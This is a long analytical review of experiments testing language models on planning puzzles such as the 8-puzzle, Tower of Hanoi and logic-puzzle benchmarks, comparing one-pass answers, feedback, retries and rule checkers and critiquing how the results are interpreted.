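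The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles on a 3 × 3 grid, with one cell empty. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order with the gap in the bottom right corner. There are 181,440 solvable positions. The hardest take 31 moves, and about 94% take 26 or fewer. Schepanowski and Ling drew 50 positions at random, ten from each of five bands of difficulty, and gave them to four models that are now old: GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. The models couldn't run code. Each answer could take up to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes.

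The 8-puzzle experiment used three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The step-by-step prompt added three solved examples with the reasoning written out. The search prompt, in the Algorithm-of-Thought style, showed the same three examples solved by scoring each possible move by how far it left the tiles from their goal positions.

On the first attempt, the model wrote its whole solution as a list of tile numbers. A program then replayed the list and stopped at the first illegal move or repeated board. The model got no feedback while writing, so an illegal move was a silent failure. Sliding a tile straight back is legal in the 8-puzzle but repeats a board, and of the three prompts, only the search prompt included an instruction to avoid it.

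GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the puzzles with the plain prompt, 22% with the step-by-step prompt and 30% with the search prompt. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the plain prompt, and fewer with the other two prompts. Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama solved none, mostly because they made illegal moves.

### One missing move

One published example shows how close a failed plan can be to a correct one. The first board below is the starting position, and the second is the position after seven legal moves.

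```
start      after 7 moves      goal
6 2 1          5 6 1          1 2 3
_ 7 3          2 _ 3          4 5 6
5 4 8          4 7 8          7 8 _
```

The model's plan had 18 moves. The eighth was tile 1, which was in the top right corner and not next to the gap, so the run ended there. The program then sent the model the second board and the rules again, with the message "Previous attempt failed: invalid move '1'" and a hint that the shortest solution from there had 12 moves. The model replied with 12 moves that solved the puzzle. They were a 6 followed by the last 11 moves of its original plan. The original plan had omitted only that one move, but it scored the same as a nonsensical answer.

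That prompt belongs to the *suggestive* condition, which names the error and gives the length of the shortest solution. The *specific* condition names the error but doesn't give the solution length. In the *repeat* condition, the program shows the board from just before the error as if it were a new puzzle, so the model can't tell that it has failed. Each condition allows up to three retries. All three conditions start from the same failed attempt, so their first retries can be compared directly, but the runs diverge after that.

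The printed follow-up prompts don't include the model's earlier plan, so the model is told that move 1 was invalid without seeing that plan. It could also infer that the move was invalid from the new board, where tile 1 isn't next to the gap. The specific message about an illegal move therefore adds little beyond a general warning to be careful.

### Results and cost

GPT-5-Thinking made the largest gain, from 30% to 68% of puzzles solved, with the search prompt and suggestive feedback. It solved 19 of the 35 puzzles that it had first failed. Its success rate rose with the amount of feedback under both the search prompt and the plain prompt.

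The other models did as well or better without any message. With the plain prompt, Gemini rose from 2% on the first attempt to its peak of 18% in the repeat condition. Suggestive feedback only matched that peak, with the search prompt. GPT-5-mini also peaked at 18%, in the repeat condition with the step-by-step prompt. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that most of the benefit there came from saved progress and another attempt, which seems right. Llama solved nothing in any condition.

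More detailed feedback sometimes went with lower success. Under the step-by-step prompt, both GPT-5 models did steadily worse as the feedback went from none to specific to suggestive. A message about an unseen plan might distract a model, and a request for an efficient path might push it towards a harder search than it needs. The decline may also be chance. With 50 puzzles, each one changes the success rate by two percentage points, and nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 31%. Chance may also have affected the 68%, since it is the best result from nine combinations of prompt and feedback for that model.

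The retries used a lot of resources. The table gives averages over the solved puzzles for each model's best combination, and Schepanowski and Ling note that the figures would be higher if the failures were included.

| Model | Solved | Attempts | Tokens | Minutes | Moves made | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 34 of 50 | 1.97 | 75,284 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 50 | 2.67 | 58,651 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 19.7 |
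| GPT-5-mini | 9 of 50 | 2.67 | 44,272 | 9.9 | 28.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-5-Thinking had solved 15 of its 34 puzzles on the first attempt, so the 19 that it solved on a retry took about 2.7 attempts each. It also made more than twice as many moves as necessary, partly because the moves in a detour still count when a run resumes from it.

### What a resumed board gives away

Schepanowski and Ling describe the repeat condition as a control for randomness and for the extra attempt, but it also controls for the checker's help. Before each retry, the checker finds the first bad move, removes it along with everything after it, and keeps the legal moves before it. The model gets no message, but it resumes from a repaired board and no longer has to notice that anything went wrong or find out where.

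In one GPT-5-mini run in the specific condition, for example, the first plan had 13 legal moves followed by an illegal one. The retry started from the board those 13 moves had reached and added six more legal moves before another error. The third attempt started only seven moves from the goal and reached it. The puzzle counts as solved in 26 moves, though the model never wrote a legal solution from the starting position.

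A rough calculation can separate the effect of saved progress from the effect of extra attempts. Suppose a puzzle needs 22 moves and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume that every error is an illegal move and every legal move leads towards the goal.

| Rule | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 9.8% |
| Four attempts, each from the starting board | 34% |
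| Four attempts, each from the last valid board | 76% |

The model and the messages are the same in the last two rows. On these assumptions, resuming more than doubles the success rate of four attempts. Even fresh attempts would raise a 30% success rate considerably by luck, so the rise from 30% to 68% doesn't measure the effect of the feedback. The difference between the suggestive and repeat conditions measures the message's contribution. Measuring the saved board's contribution would require a fourth condition in which every retry started from the original position.

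The calculation probably overstates the help in practice, because legal moves often bring the puzzle no closer to a solution. Gemini failed the puzzle shown above with the step-by-step prompt, even after three retries in the repeat condition. It made 8, 2, 0 and 6 legal moves in its four attempts. The tiles' total distance from their places, counted in cells, fell from 13 to 11 in the first eight moves and was still 11 after the other eight.

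Resuming also helps only after some kinds of failure. If the model ran out of time without giving an answer, the program had no moves to keep, so the repeat condition was just another attempt from the original board.

### The length of the shortest solution

The hint in the suggestive condition came from a search program that solved the position exactly and reported only the number of moves. A person with a physical puzzle would not have this number and, in general, could only be sure of it by searching for the solution.

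The number can help a model decide how far to search. A model told that the solution takes 12 moves can abandon a line of 25, and one that has found nothing at six moves can search deeper. A player who could get the number after every move could solve the puzzle by taking back each move that raised it, since there are never more than four legal moves to try. Schepanowski and Ling gave it only once per retry, which is far less help, though the program recalculated it for each new board.

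In one run, GPT-5-Thinking timed out on its first attempt, and the hint for the retry gave the distance to the goal as 22 moves. That retry ended in a repeated board. The program kept seven of its moves, which brought the goal only one move closer, so the next hint was 21. The second retry made nine legal moves and reduced the distance to 16. The third timed out, even though it started from an easier puzzle than the original and the hint gave the exact length of the solution.

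The suggestive condition differs from the specific one only by the hint, so the study can measure the hint's effect, at least on the first retry. The 68% figure doesn't measure how well GPT-5-Thinking would use ordinary feedback, since few real environments report the distance to the goal.

### A list of legal moves, and no solved puzzles

Many of the failures had come from illegal moves, so Schepanowski and Ling tried to eliminate illegal moves in a separate condition. The program showed the model the current board, the previous move and a list of the legal moves, and the model replied with a single number. The program made the move and called the model again with the new board, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any of the puzzles.

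Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because of a repeated board, as did 92% of Gemini's and 86% of Llama's. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided loops, but in 68% of its runs it used all 50 moves without reaching the goal. Schepanowski and Ling interpret these results as a failure of planning. They argue that because the program determined which moves were legal, the remaining weakness had to be in choosing among them. *SokoBench* (2026), which tests models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, cites their study as evidence that models plan badly without tools.

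But the list of legal moves wasn't the only change. The model now made one decision per call and started each call without its earlier reasoning. On the first attempt it could at least think through a whole route, find a dead end and go back before answering. The prompt also asked for the single move that made the most progress towards the goal. That is poor advice on many boards, such as this one, which GPT-5-Thinking reached in its reasoning during the run described above:

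```
1 3 2
4 _ 6
7 8 5
```

All four legal moves take a tile further from its place. A player who looks one move ahead has to make the position worse, and on the next turn the most obvious improvement is often to undo that move. A player following a plan would know why it had made the move, but here the model had to work out the reason again from the board at every call.

The rule on loops was also harsher in the valid-move condition, where a repeated board ended the run permanently. After a whole-plan attempt, a repeated board led to a retry from the position before it. The valid-move condition gave the most help with legality, yet a legal move could end the run even though a loop in the 8-puzzle only wastes moves.

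Schepanowski and Ling anticipate part of this objection. The prompt told the model not to undo the previous move, and a model whose preferences changed between calls could still have chosen something else from the list. For immediate reversals, they have a point. In Llama's published run, the model slid tile 1 into the gap, saw on the next call that its previous move was 1, and answered 1 again. (The instruction was attached to a sentence about choosing between equally good moves, so a model could take it as a rule for ties, but that is a generous reading.)

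Their reply doesn't work for longer loops. Without an immediate reversal, the shortest way back to an earlier board takes 12 moves, with the blank going three times round a 2 × 2 square. The model saw only its last move, so it couldn't detect a return to a board from 12 moves before. Counting the loops by length would show how many came from failing to follow an instruction and how many from missing memory.

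The strongest evidence for weak planning comes from GPT-5-mini, because loops ended few of its runs. It made about 47 legal moves per puzzle on average, but these reduced the tiles' total distance from their goal positions by only about six cells. The 50-move limit was perhaps less generous than it looks, since the puzzles GPT-5-Thinking solved in its best retry condition took 48.9 moves on average. Still, GPT-5-mini made so little progress that it was moving tiles without much direction.

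The fairest comparison for the valid-move prompt is the plain prompt, which it resembled. GPT-5-Thinking solved four of 50 puzzles with the plain prompt and none with the valid-move prompt. That difference is too small to establish that the list made the model worse. The more informative result is that preventing illegal moves didn't increase the number of puzzles solved.

### One move per call in other puzzles

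Later work suggests that a model can cope with one move per call if it keeps a record of what it has done. In *Blocksworld*, a standard planning problem, the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 102 Blocksworld problems in two ways. In one, the model wrote a whole plan and, if the plan was invalid, started over with no feedback. In the other, it made one move at a time and saw the result. It could also ask for the legal moves, look up its past moves and reset the puzzle. Both versions had three minutes per problem.

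Haiku solved 65 problems with whole plans and 68 with single moves. With one run per problem, that difference is too small to mean much, but performance did not collapse. Haiku used about 255,000 tokens per solution with single moves and 45,000 with whole plans. The extra freedom of single moves also led to a new kind of failure. In six problems, Haiku declared the problem unsolvable and stopped, although it solved four of those six with whole plans.

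Göbel and colleagues changed the puzzle and the model as well as the rules, so their result can't show which missing feature caused the models to fail at the 8-puzzle. It does make it unlikely that the single-move format alone was the cause. A player with no memory whose run ends at the first repeated board faces a different test from one who can look back and reset.

The number of moves between looks at the board can also matter for a single model. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on sliding puzzles and allowed it 15 decisions per puzzle, each covering up to eight moves. When they fixed the number of moves per decision, the model did best with three, solving 45.3% of puzzles. When it chose the number each time, it solved 60.9%. Fewer moves per decision let the model see its errors sooner, but a model making one move per decision could make only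 15 moves in total. The result therefore reflects both the benefit of looking and the share of the budget each look uses, much as results in the 8-puzzle do under the 50-move limit.

### Sliding puzzles a year later

Cheng and Ling (2026) tested newer models in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*. They used 4 × 4 boards, some with blocked cells, and asked for the whole solution in one answer, without tools or feedback. The main set had 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

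| Model | Reached the goal | Legal plan that missed the goal | Illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 (each) | 960 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 802 | 142 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 808 | 135 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 576 | 338 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 538 | 389 | 33 |

OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 completed every plan, both on the main set and on a further set whose shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves. Their plans usually weren't the shortest possible, and Astra's averaged about eight extra moves on the main set. But the 2025 conclusion that models can't track a board or reach a goal without tools no longer holds for the best models.

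The weaker models now fail in a different way. Only 112 of their 1,116 failed plans contained an illegal move. In the rest, every move was legal but the final board was wrong. A checker that flagged only illegal moves would have missed these failures, about nine in ten. The specific condition of 2025 would have caught them, because its feedback also covered plans that stopped short of the goal.

The new boards were larger but easier in one respect. Cheng and Ling chose only positions with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. This excludes boards like the one above, where every available move takes a tile farther from its place. Random 8-puzzle positions often require such moves. A model that completes 60-move plans without an error probably wouldn't fail most 8-puzzles, but the experiment didn't test that.

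Cheng and Ling also did not repeat the three kinds of retry or the list of legal moves. The three strongest models never failed on their boards, so a retry would have had nothing to correct. A new comparison of feedback would need harder positions for those models, or models such as Luna and Haiku, which still missed the goal in at least 40% of their attempts.

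## Tower of Hanoi in one pass and move by move

In the 8-puzzle, finding a good route takes search, so it's hard to tell whether a model that failed planned badly or made a mistake in carrying out its plan. The Tower of Hanoi needs no search, because a short rule gives every move. Researchers have tested models on it in one pass, with no feedback until the end, and one move at a time, with a program that blocks illegal moves. In the one study that compared the two methods, models from 2025 did worse when they played one move at a time.

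### The puzzle and its rule

The player has to move *n* discs from the first peg to the third. The largest disc can't move until the other *n* − 1 discs are on the middle peg, and they then have to move again to get on top of it. If T(*n*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

T(*n*) = 2 T(*n* − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

which gives T(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take just over a million.

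A player can solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs by alternating two kinds of move. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed cycle, which is first, middle, third for an even number of discs and first, third, middle for an odd number. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

### One pass with a check at the end

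In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules, a solved example with three discs, and puzzles with up to 12 discs. The model wrote its whole solution as a list of moves. A simulator then replayed the list, checking that each disc to be moved was on top of its peg and wasn't going onto a smaller one. A solution failed if it contained an illegal move or ended in the wrong position, but not if it merely used more moves than necessary.

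The study covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini, all now old. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it could reason at length before answering, solved nearly every five-disc puzzle. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles but collapsed at nine discs. (25 attempts can't produce 18.2%. Shojaee and colleagues dropped answers in the wrong format, and 4 successes out of 22 would give that figure.)

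Most failed solutions broke a rule early. The first error typically came around move 40 to 50 of 255 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12, although the same method solves both. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models didn't apply a consistent method. They also found that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even though they had tokens left.

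### How much of the collapse is length

Critics replied that the test measures how long a model can write without a mistake, more than how well it reasons. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, made this objection in two forms. The first concerns the output limit of 64,000 tokens, which a 13-disc solution uses up at about eight tokens per move. This justifies leaving out the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 discs. But an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain a mistake at move 45.

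The second version is that small errors compound. Khan and colleagues calculated that a model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would still fail more than half of all 13-disc puzzles. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results on smaller puzzles. A rate that put the first mistake around move 45 would also cause mistakes in about half of all 31-move solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of those right, so its errors must have become more frequent on longer puzzles.

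Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for that. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for only the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle and varied *c*, which changed the length of the answer but not the puzzle. They labelled the discs in random order to stop the models reciting a memorised solution, and supplied a rule that identifies the disc to move from the binary form of the move number. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew.

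In their account, a model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the earlier text, is slightly off at every step. These small deviations add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on a noise rate *r* and on the number of directions in which an error can go. With two directions, their formula reduces to

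accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r c*²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate. Both columns assume 99% accuracy on the five-disc puzzle.

| Discs | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99% | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% | 67% |
| 7 | 127 | 96% | 24% |
| 8 | 255 | 92% | 7% |

The last column looks much more like the collapse Shojaee and colleagues observed. A sudden collapse is therefore compatible with a model that has the right procedure but gradually becomes less accurate in carrying it out. The good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, since other kinds of accumulating error could produce a similar curve.

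Shojaee and colleagues had also tested whether the collapse comes from the randomness with which models choose words. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes that randomness, and it collapsed at eight discs, slightly earlier than it had with random sampling. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but the cause could still be errors that build up inside the model's own computation.

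### Giving the model the algorithm, or a computer

Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode for the standard recursive solution to the prompt, which should help a model that failed because it couldn't work out a method. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a strategy.

Their critics can accept nearly all of that. The models had probably seen the recursive solution many times in training, so they may have learned nothing new from the pseudocode. They also still had to keep track of eight or more levels of nested instructions. The experiment shows that the lack of a method wasn't the main problem.

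To check that the result wasn't limited to a famous puzzle, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides on a line with one empty cell by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing checker. Supplying an algorithm didn't help either, but this algorithm was a backtracking search, which tries moves until something works. A model following it still had to explore the puzzle, so the result is weaker evidence about whether models can carry out known steps.

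Khan and colleagues proposed letting the models run code instead. They argued that the test had forced models to write out thousands of moves when they could have written a program, and they described the collapse as an "agentic gap", a lack of tools rather than of reasoning. Their experiments used river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be together. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved puzzles with up to five pairs.

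At 20 pairs, GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and submitted its output without detecting the fault. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty, but its program simulated the crossings and reported the failure, and the model switched to a method that worked. The program was in effect a checker that exposed an otherwise silent failure. This account covers only a few conversations about another puzzle, so it can't show how much tools would reduce the collapse on Tower of Hanoi.

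Shojaee and colleagues replied that using a tool would defeat the purpose, as software would in an exam on integration by hand. That's a fair defence of a test of unaided execution, but the score is harder to defend as a measure of reasoning in general, since their own algorithm experiment suggests that execution is the bottleneck.

### One tool call per move

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Su, Marques and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that kept track of the puzzle. The model made each move through a tool call, a structured request naming the peg to take a disc from and the peg to put it on. The program blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each call. The model's input also included its full move history, and it could end the game when it judged that it had finished.

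An illegal move could therefore no longer ruin a run, and the model didn't have to remember where the discs were. For comparison, the same models wrote whole solutions in one pass. Su and colleagues limited these answers to 30,000 tokens and found that none reached the limit at up to eight discs. This also contradicts an estimate by another critic, Alex Lawsen, that even seven discs would need more than 64,000 tokens. Lawsen had assumed that a model writes out the full list of moves again at every step.

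Both models collapsed at fewer discs with the program's help than without it. They got stuck in loops, returning to earlier positions. At eight discs, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves from the same position about 40% of the time. A player choosing at random among three legal moves would repeat a given pair of moves only one time in nine.

Loops also ended most runs in the 8-puzzle when models chose from a list of legal moves, but there the model saw only its previous move. Here the models looped even with their whole history, so missing information can't explain the loops. The models may have failed to use a long history, or they may have strongly preferred certain moves in certain positions.

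Su and colleagues favour the idea of a fixed preference. They compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a random one, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical choices to 1 for no overlap. As discs were added, the models' choices grew less like either player's. The distance from random play is less informative than the distance from perfect play, because even a truly random player would score about 0.46 against the random standard if it visited each position only once.

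The researchers ran each test only once, used two models that are now old, and did not give those models extended reasoning in the move-by-move version. One unlucky run could change the puzzle size at which a model appears to collapse. They also point out that the one-pass format may have had an advantage, because a model can recite a solution from its training data. In the interactive version, one odd move puts the model in a position that few written solutions contain.

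### Legal moves and useful moves

The result is less strange once we count the moves the program ruled out. Of the six possible moves between pegs, two are legal when all the discs are on one peg. Su and colleagues prove that exactly three are legal in every other position. The smallest disc is always on top of its peg and can move to either of the other two. The third legal move is between those two pegs, where the smaller of the two top discs can move onto the other peg but not the reverse.

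The program blocks half the possible moves, but a model that understands the rules would avoid these anyway. Of the remaining three, only one is on the shortest route. The program gives feedback on whether a move breaks a rule (*feedback on legality*), but not on whether it brings the player closer to the goal (*feedback on progress*), although a model could in principle work that out from the position.

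Suppose a player with eight discs starts by moving the smallest disc to the third peg instead of the middle one. If the player then follows the usual pattern without another mistake, but with the smallest disc cycling in the wrong direction, the whole stack arrives on the middle peg instead of the third after 255 legal moves. A program that checked only legality would have accepted every move. Feedback on progress would have revealed the mistake after the first move, when correcting it would have taken one extra move.

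Knowing only which moves are legal also gives little guidance to a player who doesn't know the method. With eight discs there are 3⁸ = 6,561 positions, and a player choosing legal moves at random would need about 576,000 moves on average to finish, far more than any test would allow.

### Single steps without a checker

Making one move per call can work much better when the model knows which move to make. In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé gave models an explicit strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, along with instructions for updating the position. There was no checker. They compared three ways of working:

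- In single-shot generation, the model wrote out the whole solution at once.
- In iterative restart, it wrote as many steps as it could, and a new call continued from the position it had reached.
- In atomic decomposition, each call produced one move and the resulting position, with no record of earlier moves apart from a move number in the Hanoi version.

Isolated steps generally gave the best results. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on the harder puzzles. For o4-mini on the Tower of Hanoi, the estimated error rate at each step was at most 8% for puzzles of up to 12 discs. Each estimate came from 25 samples, so 8% means two errors. Most errors were in choosing the move rather than updating the position. If the same is true of the models that Su and colleagues tested, returning the correct position after every move addressed the less common kind of error.

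The two studies used different models and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the strategy, but it still seems the most likely reason for the better results. The Hanoi prompt reduced each move to looking up the smallest disc's next peg or finding the one legal move that didn't involve that disc. This gave the model information about which move would make progress before it moved. Confirming that a move was legal doesn't provide that information.

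When each step is isolated, a mistake goes unnoticed because the next call starts from the wrong position and has no earlier record to compare it with. Pushkin and Abbé call this the *no-recovery bottleneck*. One remedy is to sample each step several times and take a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used single-step calls, voting and a filter for suspicious answers to complete the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error.

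Voting works when errors are independent and fairly rare. Suppose a model gets a step wrong 8% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer is three votes ahead. The wrong answer then wins about once in 1,500 steps. But if the model is wrong 60% of the time, the same procedure lowers its chance of getting the step right from 40% to 23%.

In Checkers Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé found that most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few. It often dropped one checker from a long row of identical ones and returned a board that was too short. A program that counted the cells would have caught this immediately, so simple feedback on validity would probably help more here than in the Tower of Hanoi, where the usual mistake is choosing the wrong move.

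Their own method, LEAD, looks ahead instead of using a checker. It first samples several answers for the next step and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it asks for eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any continuation that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next step. A model that gets a hard step wrong when it starts there may get it right when it arrives from an easier position. These are the success rates for o4-mini, from 50 runs each:

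| Checkers of each colour | Moves | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

At 13 checkers of each colour, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting and 460,000 for isolated steps. LEAD also needs some of the first answers to disagree in order to trigger its lookahead. With 17 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2's answers often agreed on the same mistake, so Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first votes to 70. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles, while isolated steps solved none.

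### Newer models in one pass

The one-pass limit has risen slowly for many models. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open-source models did well with three to five discs and failed completely with six or more. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. All six solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth.

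In that study, Utsho and colleagues use "collapse" more narrowly, for cases where a model gave no complete, readable answer within its budget. They recorded a complete answer that broke a rule as a failure. GPT-5 Pro's collapse is therefore not evidence that it chose an illegal move. It may have used up its budget, stopped early or used the wrong format, and a checker that blocked illegal moves would not have helped with any of these problems.

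The strongest models of late 2026 would probably get further, since Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 completed every 60-move sliding-puzzle plan that Cheng and Ling set them. But six discs require 63 moves, and eight require 255.

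## Logic puzzles with and without a rule checker

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, the program blocked every illegal move. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a test built from pencil-and-paper logic puzzles, lets the model break the rules and choose when to run the rule checker. It also gives the same models the same puzzles without a checker, and some of them solve far fewer. It's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the checker, because the models that have it also get many turns, a stored board and the option of starting over.

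### The puzzles and the checker

The collection has 62,231 puzzles of 94 types, including Sudoku. In Heyawake, the player shades cells in a grid divided into rooms, and no two shaded cells may be adjacent. In Light Up, the player places lights that illuminate the whole grid without shining on each other. A solver confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution. The benchmark uses 300 of the puzzles, 15 from each of 20 types. Approximate Labs tested 51 models.

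In *direct mode*, the model gets the rules, a solved example and the board, and replies once with a complete list of moves. Any mistake in that list is a silent failure. In *agentic mode*, the model has tools to make one or more moves, check the board, redraw it, reread the rules, reset the puzzle or give up. According to the release post, Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the checker reports which rule the board breaks and where. One of its messages is "Two shaded cells are adjacent". (The project's documentation gives this as an example from Nurikabe, but it fits Heyawake better, since shaded cells in Nurikabe have to connect.)

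A careful player could work out everything in such a message from the board and the rules, so the checker is more like a set of software tests than an answer key. A checker that compared each cell with the unique solution would reveal much more. In a puzzle where every cell is either shaded or unshaded, it would reveal the right state of any cell the player tried.

The rule checker also misses many mistakes. Suppose the top row of a 4 × 4 Sudoku reads 1, blank, blank, 4, and there is a 2 further down the third column. The second cell has to be 2, but the player writes 3. This breaks no rule as long as there is no other 3 in that column or block. The player then completes the row with a 2, and the checker reports two 2s in the third column. The message is correct, but the original mistake is the 3 in the second column.

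Mistakes that don't yet break an obvious rule can lower accuracy at least as much as broken rules do. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a solution to Bridges, a puzzle about connecting numbered islands, and asked it to continue. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points when they put a broken rule in the opening without warning, and by 20.8 points when they replaced the opening with a wrong path that didn't yet break any obvious rule. On Undead, a puzzle about lines of sight through mirrors, both changes lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The comparison is a little uneven, since the wrong path replaced the whole opening and the broken rule was a single fault at its end, but a rule checker would have caught only the broken rule.

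### Feedback on request

In agentic mode, the program shows the new board after every move but reports broken rules only when the model calls the checker. How long an error goes unreported therefore depends partly on the model. A model that checks after every move gets almost immediate feedback, while one that fills the whole grid first gets a list of problems at the end.

The prompt may discourage checking because it tells the model that its grade depends on the number of tool calls and moves as well as on solving the puzzle. The published success rate counts only solved puzzles, so making fewer calls would not in itself raise the model's score.

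The model also gets one piece of feedback that it doesn't request. If it stops before solving the puzzle, the program replies, "Not done yet, keep going!! Puzzle isn't complete." Because this reply reveals that the puzzle is unsolved, the model can't submit a wrong answer as if it were correct. The run continues until the model solves the puzzle, gives up, reaches 5,000 moves or encounters a technical error.

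The agentic score therefore depends on whether a model asks for help, whether it can use the answer and how long it keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking and GPT-5.2 without reasoning each solved one puzzle out of 300 in direct mode. In agentic mode, both models tried the same 30 puzzles, and Claude solved nine while GPT-5.2 solved none. Claude may be much better at using the checker, but GPT-5.2 may also have given up sooner, since its attempts cost an average of $0.61 each, compared with $10.89 for Claude's. Approximate Labs recorded every agentic run for replay, so researchers could count how often each model called the checker and see what it did next.

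### Results on matched puzzles

GPT-5.2 at maximum reasoning effort solved 27.0% of the 300 puzzles in direct mode and 56.0% of a subset of 84 in agentic mode, a difference of 29.0 points. But the 84 puzzles were harder for it than the full set. It solved 17 of them (20.2%) in direct mode and 47 in agentic mode, so its gain on the same puzzles was 35.7 points.

For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, the correction has the opposite effect and reduces the gain. The headline gain is 6.0 points, from 27.3% to 33.3%. On the same 84 puzzles, the gain is 4.8 points, from 28.6% (24 solved) to 33.3% (28 solved). With one run per puzzle, a difference of four puzzles could easily be chance.

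Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 went from solving 0.3% of the full set to solving 30.0% of the 30-puzzle set. The difference in puzzle sets hardly affects this comparison, because the model solved none of those 30 puzzles in direct mode.

The ranking of the two strongest models depends on the mode. On the 84 shared puzzles, Claude with extended thinking led by seven in direct mode, and GPT-5.2 led by 19 in agentic mode. The table shows how several configurations did in each mode, but scores on 30 puzzles aren't directly comparable with scores on 84.

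| Model and setting | Direct mode, 300 puzzles | Agentic mode | Agentic runs ended by technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 33 |
| GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 27.0% | 47 of 84 (56.0%) | 29 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 20.7% | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 9.3% | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 0 |
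| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0.3% | 9 of 30 (30.0%) | 20 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.3% | 0 of 30 | 0 |

Claude without extended thinking solved 27 fewer puzzles than GPT-5.2 at medium effort in direct mode, but two more in agentic mode. The two-puzzle lead means little, though chance is unlikely to explain why such a large deficit disappeared.

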